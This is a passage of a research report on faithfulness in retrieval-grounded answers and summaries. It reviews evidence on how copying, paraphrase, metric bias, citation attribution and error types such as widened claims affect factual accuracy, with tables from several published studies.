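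However, a judge model also has knowledge from its training, which can affect its scores. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles that other researchers had altered to state something false. GPT-4o-mini scored a false claim that the altered article supported and a true claim that it did not. It preferred the true, unsupported claim in 3.1 percent of cases, but with unaltered articles it preferred the unsupported claim in only 0.2 percent. The judge was sometimes rating factuality instead of faithfulness. The rate is low, and newer judges may do better, but the errors would be concentrated on recent or unusual facts that conflict with what the judge learned in training, which is where retrieval is most useful.

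Public leaderboards use automatic scoring to compare many models. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding combines scores from several language models, and Vectara's hallucination leaderboard uses a trained classifier. A model's rank on either depends partly on how the scorer treats reworded text.

Using the same model to label training data and score the results creates another risk. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the errors in their training data and, through G-Eval, to score the trained models. If GPT-4o wrongly marks some paraphrases as unsupported, the trained models will learn to avoid those paraphrases, and G-Eval will score the models higher for it. The researchers also used AlignScore and another automatic metric, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

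### Why scores rise with copying

Ladhak and colleagues plotted three faithfulness scores (FactCC, a later version of DAE, and a general entailment classifier) against copy coverage for several headline-writing models. All three scores rose with coverage. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by making it copy more, without making it better at rewording.

People also found the models that copied more to be more faithful, so an accurate metric would show the same slope. The slope therefore doesn't prove that the metrics are biased. The test is whether they follow copying more closely than they follow human judgment.

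Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found that two faithfulness measures, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with copy density than with human ratings. They used human ratings of summaries that 16 systems produced from CNN and Daily Mail articles. FactCC's correlation was 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with copy density. DAE's was 0.38 with the ratings and 0.76 with density. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC.

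A metric like this can look accurate on a mixed group of systems, where the heavy copiers really are more faithful, so it should also be tested on systems that copy similar amounts. Durmus and colleagues checked how often each metric picked the more faithful of two systems, first across all pairs and then only among systems that were both abstractive and highly rated for faithfulness. The last row shows their own metric.

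| Metric | Correct, all pairs | Correct, abstractive and faithful systems only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

On the second group, the existing metrics did worse than random guessing. The systems in this group matter most to anyone who wants answers that are both reworded and accurate. They were close in quality, so any metric was likely to do somewhat worse on them, but guessing would still have scored about 50 percent.

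Durmus and colleagues built the metric in the last row by training a faithfulness classifier together with a component that predicted copy density from the classifier's internal representation of the text. They adjusted the classifier to make that prediction fail, which made it rely more on other evidence. The resulting metric did better on both groups. Dependence on copying is therefore a fault of particular metrics, and training can reduce it.

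The researchers found the same pattern in a task closer to retrieval-grounded generation, where a chatbot replies using a passage from Wikipedia. A classifier designed to check whether the passage supported the reply correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human judgments (0.37).

Some newer metrics have related problems. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that contained errors and appended a random sentence from the source. Although the errors remained, AlignScore, MiniCheck and two other metrics gave the longer summaries much higher scores. The increase was often as large as that from correcting the errors. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were the exceptions.

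Averaging explains part of this. Adding a copied sentence that scores 1.0 to an unsupported sentence that scores 0.2 raises the average to 0.6, and the summary does then contain a larger share of supported sentences. But averaging cannot explain why adding a meaningless stock phrase such as "the document discusses" also raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15. In one hand-picked example, such a phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49.

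Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics, including GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the cases where this classifier was confident but wrong than on those where surface features were enough to predict the label.

### Changing the wording while keeping the meaning

A direct way to look for bias against rewording is to paraphrase a summary without changing its meaning and score it again. Any change in the score is then due to the wording. In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase 711 summaries of long documents, with instructions not to omit information or change the meaning. Here are the average scores before and after.

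| Summaries | AlignScore, original | AlignScore, paraphrased | MiniCheck, original | MiniCheck, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court judgments | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Science fiction stories | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Computer science papers | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

AlignScore lost more than a quarter of its score on the court judgments but little elsewhere, perhaps because legal summaries tend to keep a judgment's exact terms and a paraphrase removes them. The score from MiniCheck, tested in a 7-billion-parameter version much larger than the original, hardly changed. This result and the one for GPT-4o-mini suggest that the better recent checkers do not penalize paraphrase as such.

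Nobody checked by hand that the paraphrases kept their meaning, although an automatic check found contradictions in at most about 2 percent of the paraphrased sentences. The researchers also had no human faithfulness ratings for the summaries, so MiniCheck's steadiness shows that its scores do not depend on the wording, but not that they are right. For example, it is hard to say whether 0.56 is a fair score for the science fiction summaries, which experts wrote.

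A human check also matters for another of the edits, in which Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite each summary with negations that left the meaning the same. MiniCheck's average on the court judgments fell from 0.84 to 0.40, which they describe as a weakness in handling logically equivalent negation. But their own sample of the edited text turns "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" into "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics", which reverses the meaning. The automatic check also flagged more than half of the sentences in these summaries as contradictions, so at least part of MiniCheck's drop was probably correct.

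Neither study provides much evidence about inference, because the edits reword, simplify or shorten a summary without adding new conclusions drawn from it. A checker could therefore pass all of these tests and still reject an entailed answer such as "The drug's effect differed by age group". Testing for that would first require annotators to agree on which inferences count as faithful.

Training data can also introduce a bias against rewording. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to prefer good summaries to bad ones. They made the bad summaries by replacing names and other details with false ones, paraphrasing some sentences and adding unsupported information. The good and bad versions therefore differ in wording as well as accuracy, and a model could learn to avoid paraphrasing along with the errors. They did try to keep the style of the two versions similar,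 because they had found that models otherwise learn the style of the preferred version instead of its faithfulness.

### Support, citation and use

The measures so far test whether the source supports the answer. When an answer has citations, evaluators can also check whether each cited passage supports the claim and whether the model used that passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that evaluators often confuse these two checks.

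Suppose a system retrieves the trial report and an unrelated article about diet, then gives Answer B and cites the diet article. The retrieved text supports the answer, but the citation is wrong. Evaluators usually detect this by running an entailment classifier on each sentence and the passage cited for it. They can also report citation coverage, the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by their cited sources. Any bias the classifier has about wording carries over to these scores.

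Suppose the system cites the trial report, but the model had already learned the result in training and would have given the same answer without the report. The report supports the answer, so a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong, but the answer didn't come from the report. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the claim and helped cause the model to make it. They use "faithful" in a different sense from the rest of this report.

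They looked for citations added after the fact in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask a question and record a short cited phrase from the answer. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the phrase was "Carl Weathers".
2. Append that phrase to a document that does not support the claim, such as an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
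3. Ask the question again with the altered document among the sources.
4. If the same phrase appears in the new answer, check whether the model cites the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936) when that document was a random one, in 57 percent when it was one the model had identified as relevant but had not cited, and in 55 percent when the model had cited it for some other statement. The model seems to have chosen some of its citations by matching words.

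Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. The figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The 12 percent figure is also less ambiguous evidence, because a document about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" gives a reader some reason to think that he was in the film, whereas a speech by Nixon does not. In a follow-up test, the model could reproduce the original phrase from the altered document alone in 14 to 21 percent of cases, so some of these documents may have given it a usable hint. The study covered one model, and the researchers discarded about a third of the cases because the answer changed.

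If an answer repeats 15 words from a retrieved page, the model probably took them from that page, unless it had memorized the same text in training. A paraphrase gives much less evidence of its source, so finding out whether the model used a passage requires an experiment like this one or a look at the model's internal workings. Lakara and colleagues measure how much of a model's attention goes to the source and how much to the words it has already written, and use this to help detect unsupported summaries. But attention is only a clue, since a model can attend to a passage and still misstate it.

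## Experiments that vary copying and count the errors

Many automatic metrics reward copying, so higher scores are weak evidence that copying makes answers more faithful. Human judgments are better evidence, particularly when the researchers also controlled how much the system copied. Most studies of this kind used news summaries. Like a retrieval-grounded system, a summarizer writes from a given text, but it has no question to answer and usually has only one source.

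### Comparing existing systems

The paper that introduced the *FEQA* metric first collected human judgments of existing summarizers, with four systems run on CNN and Daily Mail articles and three on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. In XSum, the target summary is the article's opening sentence, which the system does not see.

They excluded every summary sentence that exactly copied a source sentence or an unbroken piece of one, reasoning that such sentences are very likely to be faithful. They also discarded sentences that made no sense. For each system, annotators then checked 200 of the remaining sentences against the article.

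| Articles | System | New three-word sequences | Faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail | PGC | 13% | 70% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | BottomUp | 42% | 64% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| XSum | PGC | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |
| XSum | TConv | 99% | 39% |

Faithfulness is much lower on XSum, where the systems reworded nearly everything. But the four systems tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles show no clear relation between rewording and faithfulness. BertSum used three times as many new phrases as PGC and had about a sixth as many unfaithful sentences, probably because it builds on BERT, a language model with extensive pretraining. The two collections also have different articles and training summaries, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop on XSum comes from rewording.

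Excluding copied sentences also affects the measured rate of faithfulness. PGC copied about 70 percent of its CNN and Daily Mail sentences, either whole or as an unbroken piece. If all of those were faithful, and 70 percent of the rest were, its overall rate would be about 91 percent. Dreyer and colleagues later had people judge the same system without excluding anything, and the rate was 92.5 percent. A system can therefore look very faithful because it copies most of its sentences, even if it often makes mistakes when it rewords.

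### Penalizing copied phrases

To isolate the effect of copying, Dreyer and colleagues took a trained model and changed only how it chose its words. They multiplied the probability of each candidate summary by a penalty for every fragment *f* that it copied:

λ(*f*) = 2^(−|*f*|²/*h*²)

Here |*f*| is the fragment's length in words and *h* sets the strength of the penalty. A copied fragment of *h* words halves the summary's score. A smaller *h* penalizes shorter fragments and so pushes the model further from the source.

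Squaring the length penalizes one long fragment much more than several short ones. With *h* = 4, a copied run of ten words multiplies the score by 0.013, while ten separate copied words multiply it by 0.65. Multiplying the penalties adds the squared lengths in the exponent. That sum is also the numerator of copy density, so the method in effect penalizes density.

The program applies the penalty while the model writes:

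1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word.
2. If a word would extend a copied run to *l* words, the program multiplies its probability by the penalty for *l* words and divides out the penalty for *l* − 1 words, which it has already applied.
3. The program keeps the several best partial summaries and repeats the process for the next word.

With *h* = 4, the first word of a copied run keeps 96 percent of its probability, but the tenth keeps only 44 percent. For the Supreme Court sentence from the section on measuring copying, an exact copy has one fragment of 15 words, and the edited version has fragments of five, five and three. The edited version's penalty is about 1,300 times milder, so the program will rank it above the exact copy unless the model assigns it a probability lower by more than that factor.

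Inverting the formula turns the penalty into a reward for copying. Dreyer and colleagues applied both to four summarization models based on BART, a pretrained language model. Two were existing models, one for CNN and Daily Mail articles and one for XSum. The researchers trained the other two on Multi-News, in which each summary covers several articles. They cut each group of articles to 800 words for one model and 500 for the other.

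In one example, a zoo's panda cub made its public debut in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries with MINT scores of 46 and 67 percent were correct. A third, at 79.5 percent, wrongly said that the cub was born that day and that the birth was streamed.

The researchers produced 17 sets of output and collected judgments on 600 summaries from each, 10,200 in total. To keep the task manageable, annotators judged one randomly chosen sentence per summary and saw only the nine source sentences most similar to it. Only 15 percent of applicants passed the qualifying test. Three annotators judged each sentence, and a statistical method combined their answers. The resulting rates correlated strongly with those from professional annotators who had read the full texts.

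Each cell in the table gives the percentage of faithful sentences, with the MINT score in parentheses. The last column gives each model's predicted faithfulness at a MINT score of 50, based on a straight line through its results.

| Training data | Reward for copying (*h* = 2) | No adjustment | Mild penalty (*h* = 4) | Strong penalty (*h* = 2) | Faithful at MINT 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
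| CNN and Daily Mail | 94.8 (9.7) | 91.2 (17.6) | 87.0 (43.5) | 76.7 (70.8) | 84.4 |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 82.2 (26.8) | 73.5 (37.0) | 68.5 (56.1) | 53.5 (76.2) | 68.9 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 73.5 (33.6) | 66.5 (45.9) | 59.7 (62.3) | 46.5 (79.7) | 64.4 |
| XSum | 51.7 (74.5) | 45.3 (80.8) | 43.7 (84.0) | 40.7 (88.3) | 56.7 |

Faithfulness falls at every step in every row. Each figure has a margin of error of two to four points, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear.

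Rewording also seems to reduce faithfulness more steeply as the model moves further from the source. For the CNN and Daily Mail model, the mild penalty raised the MINT score by 26 points and lowered faithfulness by four. The strong penalty raised MINT by another 27 points and lowered faithfulness by another ten. Both Multi-News models show the same pattern.

A penalty makes a model choose words to which it assigns lower probability, which could cause errors even if rewording alone did not. The mild penalty doesn't seem to have damaged the CNN and Daily Mail summaries overall. Their overlap with human-written summaries hardly changed, and people preferred them to the unpenalized ones in a separate evaluation of informativeness and coherence. On XSum, people preferred the unpenalized summaries, so the penalty itself may have done some harm there.

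### The effect of training data

Faithfulness depends on more than the amount of copying. When both models have a MINT score of 50, the CNN and Daily Mail model is faithful 84.4 percent of the time and the XSum model 56.7 percent. That 28-point gap is nearly twice the drop that the strong penalty caused in the CNN and Daily Mail model.

The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because even a stronger reward for copying (*h* = 1) lowered that model's MINT score only to 55.8. At that score, its faithfulness was 53.7 percent. The CNN and Daily Mail model reworded considerably more and still had a faithfulness of 76.7 percent, so the gap doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

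One likely cause is that models trained on XSum learn to add facts that are not in their input. They learn to predict the opening sentence of a news article from the rest, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest does not repeat. Ladhak and colleagues avoided XSum for this reason, citing a finding by Maynez and colleagues that almost 77 percent of its target summaries contain unsupported content. Dreyer and colleagues put the opening sentences back before annotators judged the XSum output, so the low scores are not due to annotators lacking facts from the original article.

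The XSum model also summarized different articles, which may have been harder. The two Multi-News models can be compared more fairly because they used the same articles and human summaries. Cutting the articles to 500 words removed more of the facts that the summaries mention. At the same level of rewording, the 500-word model was less faithful than the other Multi-News model, at 64.4 percent compared with 68.9 percent.

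Faithfulness also depends on the system. In a second set of 4,200 judgments, Dreyer and colleagues compared BART with four other summarizers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, BART and BottomUp had almost the same MINT score, about 17 percent, but BART was faithful 91 percent of the time and BottomUp 67 percent.

Dreyer and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems should therefore account for rewording. They propose a combined score, (2*F* + *A*)/3, where *F* is the percentage of faithful sentences and *A* is the MINT score. The CNN and Daily Mail model scores highest under the strong penalty, at 74.7 compared with 66.7 for no adjustment, although its rate of unfaithful sentences rises from 9 to 23 percent. The result depends on the weights, and the researchers acknowledge that these have no single correct value. In answers to medical questions, accepting that many more unfaithful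 sentences for the sake of rewording would be hard to defend.

### Training models to copy different amounts

Ladhak and colleagues varied copying through the training data instead. They used Gigaword, a collection of about four million news articles. The model's task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. They divided the examples into four groups of roughly equal size by copy coverage, the share of a headline's words that occur in that sentence. Sentences and headlines had similar average lengths in all four groups, so length is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

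They then trained a separate BART model on each group, without encouraging faithfulness in training, and a baseline model on all the data. The models wrote headlines for the same 200 articles. Three crowd workers judged whether each headline was faithful, and the score is the average percentage of workers who judged a headline faithful.

| Model | Coverage | Faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
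| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all the data (baseline) | 76.1% | 83.3% |

Plotting the first four rows and joining the points gives a curve of an ordinary model's faithfulness at each level of copying. It bends the same way as the results from the decoding penalty. Faithfulness falls by 2.5 points as coverage drops from 87 to 74 percent, by 7.2 over the next 13 points of coverage, and by 7.7 over the ten after that.

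The curve gives a fairer standard for judging new methods, because it allows for any extra copying. Effective faithfulness is a system's score minus the curve's value at the same coverage:

effective faithfulness = *F*(system) − *F*(curve at the system's coverage)

A positive result means the system is more faithful than a plain model that copies just as much. Ladhak and colleagues applied this test to two published methods. The first, Loss Truncation, drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, because many contain unsupported content. The second uses the DAE metric to find unsupported words in the training summaries and trains the model only on the remaining words. Both methods could easily encourage copying, since reworded text is harder to predict and DAE sometimes marks valid rewording as unsupported.

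Both appear to work if one looks only at faithfulness. The table compares them with the curve, using straight lines between its four points.

| Model | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at that coverage | Effective faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |

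Both methods raised faithfulness by three or four points over the baseline, but they also raised coverage. Neither reached the curve, so a plain model trained on headlines that copy more from their articles would have done at least as well. Ladhak and colleagues conclude from results like these that the improvements came mainly from extra copying.

The Gigaword figures do not fully support that conclusion. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points and faithfulness by 3.8, but on this part of the curve that much extra coverage accounts for only about 0.6 points of faithfulness. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between the baseline and the curve. It isn't clear why the baseline was below the curve, though its training data included the least extractive headlines, which may have made it less faithful. With only 200 articles, differences of a point or so from the curve could also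 be chance. The safer conclusion is that neither method showed any advantage on Gigaword over a plain model that copies as much.

Ladhak and colleagues ran the same test on how-to articles from WikiHow. The models that copied more were again more faithful, and the DAE-based method did beat the curve. But the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for the WikiHow baseline, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers also built a system that beat the curve on both datasets by choosing among the four models' outputs.

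The training experiment has a weakness that the decoding experiment avoids. A headline describes a whole article, but the model sees only the first sentence. Headlines that share few words with that sentence probably contain more facts from later in the article, so the model trained on them may have learned to invent details as well as to reword. Dreyer and colleagues kept the training data fixed when they changed the penalty, which rules out this explanation for their results. Ladhak and colleagues let each model write as it had learned to, so a penalty that forces unlikely words cannot explain their results. Since both experiments showed a clear drop, rewording itself probably caused some of it.

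### Copying and errors in retrieval-grounded answers

The evidence from retrieval-grounded generation is weaker. Long and colleagues compared how much six models copied in their answers to 839 RAGTruth questions with how many unsupported words annotators had marked. Models that copied more, as measured by coverage and density, tended to have fewer marked words relative to the length of their answers. The paper shows this in a chart but gives no correlation coefficient.

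A pattern across six models cannot show that copying prevents errors. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models also differ in many ways besides copying. A more capable model, or one with more training in answering from documents, might both copy more and make fewer errors. If so, making a weaker model copy more might not reduce its errors.

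Length and detail can also affect how many errors a model makes. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries that several recent models wrote of scientific papers. All except Gemma 3 considerably exceeded the intended length, and gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, gave more specific details than the others. A specific claim is easier to get wrong than a vague one, however it is worded.

Researchers could run a better test on the RAGTruth data by comparing more and less extractive answers from the same model. Even then, differences in question difficulty could skew the comparison. A model can easily copy a correct answer from a single source sentence, but when the answer is scattered over several passages, it has to reword more and is more likely to make a mistake. To rule this out, researchers have to vary how much the model copies while keeping the question the same.

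Long and colleagues varied the amount of copying by changing the prompts. They gave four models the RAGTruth questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a procedure in which one instance of the model writes an answer and another criticizes it until the answer copies enough of the source. The table gives the scores from two automatic metrics.

| Model | MiniCheck, ordinary | MiniCheck, copying | AlignScore, ordinary | AlignScore, copying |
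| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 63.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0 | 77.3 | 65.3 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.0 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 56.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 90.0 |

The gains are large, but copying may not explain all of them. The critic also comments on faithfulness, relevance and fluency, so the final answer benefits from several rounds of general editing. AlignScore can also penalize rewording, as the paraphrase test in the previous section showed, and its scores rose more than MiniCheck's for the three larger models. Rewording hardly changed MiniCheck's scores in that test, so the MiniCheck gains of 13 to 21 points are better evidence. No human annotators checked these answers.

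Another of their prompts, which had the model copy relevant sentences and write short links between them, gave a less favorable result. Both metrics scored these answers well above the ordinary ones. But a language-model judge that compared answers in pairs for two kinds of hallucination ranked them below the ordinary answers for three of the four models. Either the judge was wrong, or the links between accurate quotations introduced errors that the metrics did not detect.

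### Newer models

The two controlled experiments used BART, which has about 400 million parameters and is far smaller than current models. Nobody has published a comparable curve for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether rewording introduces fewer errors in such a model than in BART. Work on abstractiveness still often uses old systems. In July 2026, Katwe and colleagues tested BART and its contemporaries but did not count errors. Worledge and colleagues compared systems at five levels of rewording, but that was in 2024. Pham and colleagues found that recent models' own sentences lack support more often than copied ones, so a gap remains. However, the copied and reworded sentences they compared were different, and the ones a model chooses to reword may express harder content.

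Other recent studies suggest that the trade-off still exists. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) compared ways of summarizing retrieved documents before answering from them. Extractive summaries scored highest for faithfulness on MiniCheck, while abstractive summaries overlapped most with the reference answers. Selecting extracts and then rewriting them kept faithfulness similarly high and improved the overlap. This suggests that a model can do some rewording with little loss of faithfulness once it has chosen the right passages, which would fit the shallow start of the older curves.

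*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when correcting errors. It started from 916 answers and compared three kinds of repair: one could only delete unsupported claims, one could also substitute text from the source, and one could write new text. Repairs with more freedom left more hallucinations, partly because deletion leaves fewer claims that could be wrong. In one case, deleting a claim with an unsupported date also removed a supported detail.

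The same experiment shows how difficult it would be to draw a new curve without human annotators, because a curve based on a single language model's judgments could be badly wrong. Three models judged the results. According to one, the repairs that could write new text reduced the share of answers with hallucinations by 28 percentage points. According to another, the reduction was 1.5 points.

*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) is the newest experiment that changes copying directly and uses human judges, though it is small. It reverses the idea of the decoding penalty by adding a constant to a candidate word's score whenever that word and the previous one also occur as a pair in the source. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant is 3, which multiplies the word's odds against unrewarded words by about 20. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, this changed the model's top choice at about one step in ten.

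Annotators compared 50 pairs of Llama summaries, with and without the reward. They considered the version with more copying more faithful in nine pairs (18 percent) and less faithful in four (8 percent), and saw no difference in the other 37 (74 percent). If the reward had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would still occur about a quarter of the time, though Iyer and Caragea describe the improvement as significant. The many ties might mean that copying matters less for this model than it did for BART, or only that the reward didn't change the summaries much.

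There is some evidence that larger models lose less faithfulness when their replies are more varied. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) had chatbots reply using a supplied passage, and compared methods that always choose the most probable word with methods that choose at random among likely words. Random choice made the replies more varied but less faithful. For Llama 2 7B, one automatic faithfulness score fell from 86.9 to 75.3. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the trade-off was most pronounced in the smaller ones.

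That result applies only loosely to copying. Yang and colleagues measured expressiveness, which includes how engaging and varied a reply is as well as whether it avoids copying. Choosing words at random can also cause errors, however much of the text comes from the source. The results from Long and colleagues' prompts suggest instead that larger models are not much better at rewording faithfully. Copying raised the MiniCheck score by about 20 points for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 is more than 80 times as large. If it were much better at rewording, it should have gained less.

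## How rewording and excerpting each change the meaning

Most of these experiments recorded whether a sentence was faithful, but not what kind of error an unfaithful sentence contained. The kind of error matters because copying prevents only some of them. A system that extracts whole sentences cannot swap two names within a sentence, but it can still mislead readers by what it leaves out.

### Five ways that rewording goes wrong

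Suppose that the invented trial report has a second sentence:

> "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 65 but had no effect in older patients. A low-salt diet helped both groups."

A system could distort this passage in at least five ways.

| Error | Reworded answer | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped qualifier | Adults who took the drug had lower blood pressure. | The age limit is missing. |
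| Widened claim | The drug lowers blood pressure in younger people. | A result from one trial has become a general rule, and "people" includes children. |
| Wrong fusion | Taken with a low-salt diet, the drug helped both groups. | The report doesn't mention any test of the two together. |
| Swapped roles | The drug helped older patients but not adults under 65. | The two groups have changed places. |
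| Outside fact | The drug, which relaxes the arteries, helped adults under 65. | Nothing in the report explains how the drug works. |

A real rewording often changes the meaning in several ways. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes the conclusion of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Over 26 weeks, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary left out the doses, the 26-week limit and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the quoted conclusion.

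*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC and European Broadcasting Union study of how chatbots answer questions about the news, includes several answers that combined facts wrongly or swapped people's roles. Gemini cited a White House page that presented US tariffs against Canada and Mexico as punishment for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking, but its answer said that the tariffs applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". Asked about a British ban on the sale and supply of disposable vapes, Gemini answered that it would be illegal to buy them, shifting the offense from the seller to the buyer. In an answer about a murder case, ChatGPT claimed that the police reopened their investigation after a court cleared the convicted man, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal.

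A summarizer can also change the meaning by adding an outside fact. Maynez and colleagues used an article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate in the London mayoral race. One summarizer called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", presumably because Nigel Farage led UKIP, a rival party, at the time.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

That phrase contains both error types that Maynez and colleagues defined. "Nigel" is extrinsic, because the name does not occur in the article. "UKIP leader" fits their definition of an intrinsic error, which misrepresents material in the source. The article mentions UKIP only as a party whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to attract.

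Later papers often define intrinsic errors more narrowly, as contradictions of the source. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) uses this definition and gives wrong pronouns and swapped names as examples. The two definitions can classify the same phrase differently. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without saying that he holds it. They count "President Obama" in a summary of that article as an intrinsic error, although the phrase is true and doesn't contradict the article. Dropping a qualifier can also misrepresent a source without strictly contradicting it, so an evaluator who looks only for contradictions may miss the error.

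The definitions also differ on invented details that conflict with the source. An answer that changes "65" to "70" contradicts the source, but the new number comes from outside it. Lakara and colleagues called such replacements intrinsic when they planted errors in their training data. They grouped paraphrases with extrinsic errors, although Maynez and colleagues do not treat paraphrase as an error. Error rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

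Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and measured both types of error in summaries written by four systems and by the BBC's journalists. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three marked as the same type of error.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
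| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' summaries are the opening sentences from XSum, so they contain many outside facts, which is why systems trained on them add facts too. The training data doesn't explain intrinsic errors as well, because every system made them more than twice as often as the journalists did.

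PtGen, which has a built-in mechanism for copying words from the article, made the fewest extrinsic errors but the most intrinsic ones. The difference in intrinsic errors between PtGen and the other systems was too small to be statistically reliable, but copying words clearly didn't stop it from misusing them.

*Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) found a similar problem with a method for correcting summaries. The method replaces a name that does not occur in the source with one that does. When it picks the wrong name, it turns an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one. The corrected summary then shares more words with its source but is still unfaithful.

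### Widened claims in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee studied widened claims in summaries of scientific papers. They looked for three changes in how a summary states a result:

- **From particular people to a whole category.** One paper reported that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". In the summary, it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change".
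- **From past to present tense.** In a coffee study, caffeine "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. In the summary, it "does not significantly increase" them.
- **From a finding to a recommendation.** One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in heart patients. In the summary, the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

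They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, using several prompts and settings. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 summarized 100 full medical articles. They then checked whether each original and each summary contained at least one of the broader forms.

Across all models, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a broad claim were twice the odds for the abstract itself. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Some models did much worse than the average. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim, first with a plain request for a summary and then with the added instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Only 20 of the original abstracts contained one.

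| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made five of these six models worse. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although the margin of error runs from a slight increase to a tripling. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 percent.

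The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for medical specialists. The experts' summaries contained broad claims about as often as the articles did. For the three models tested on these articles, the odds of a summary containing such claims were 4.85 times as high as for the experts. This is a demanding standard, because specialists writing for other specialists have less reason to exaggerate than, for example, university press offices.

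Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Their own counts suggest this overrates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest version they tested. It made broad claims in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as many as in the abstracts. It widened the claims in 22 abstracts and narrowed them in only two, a split that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tries.

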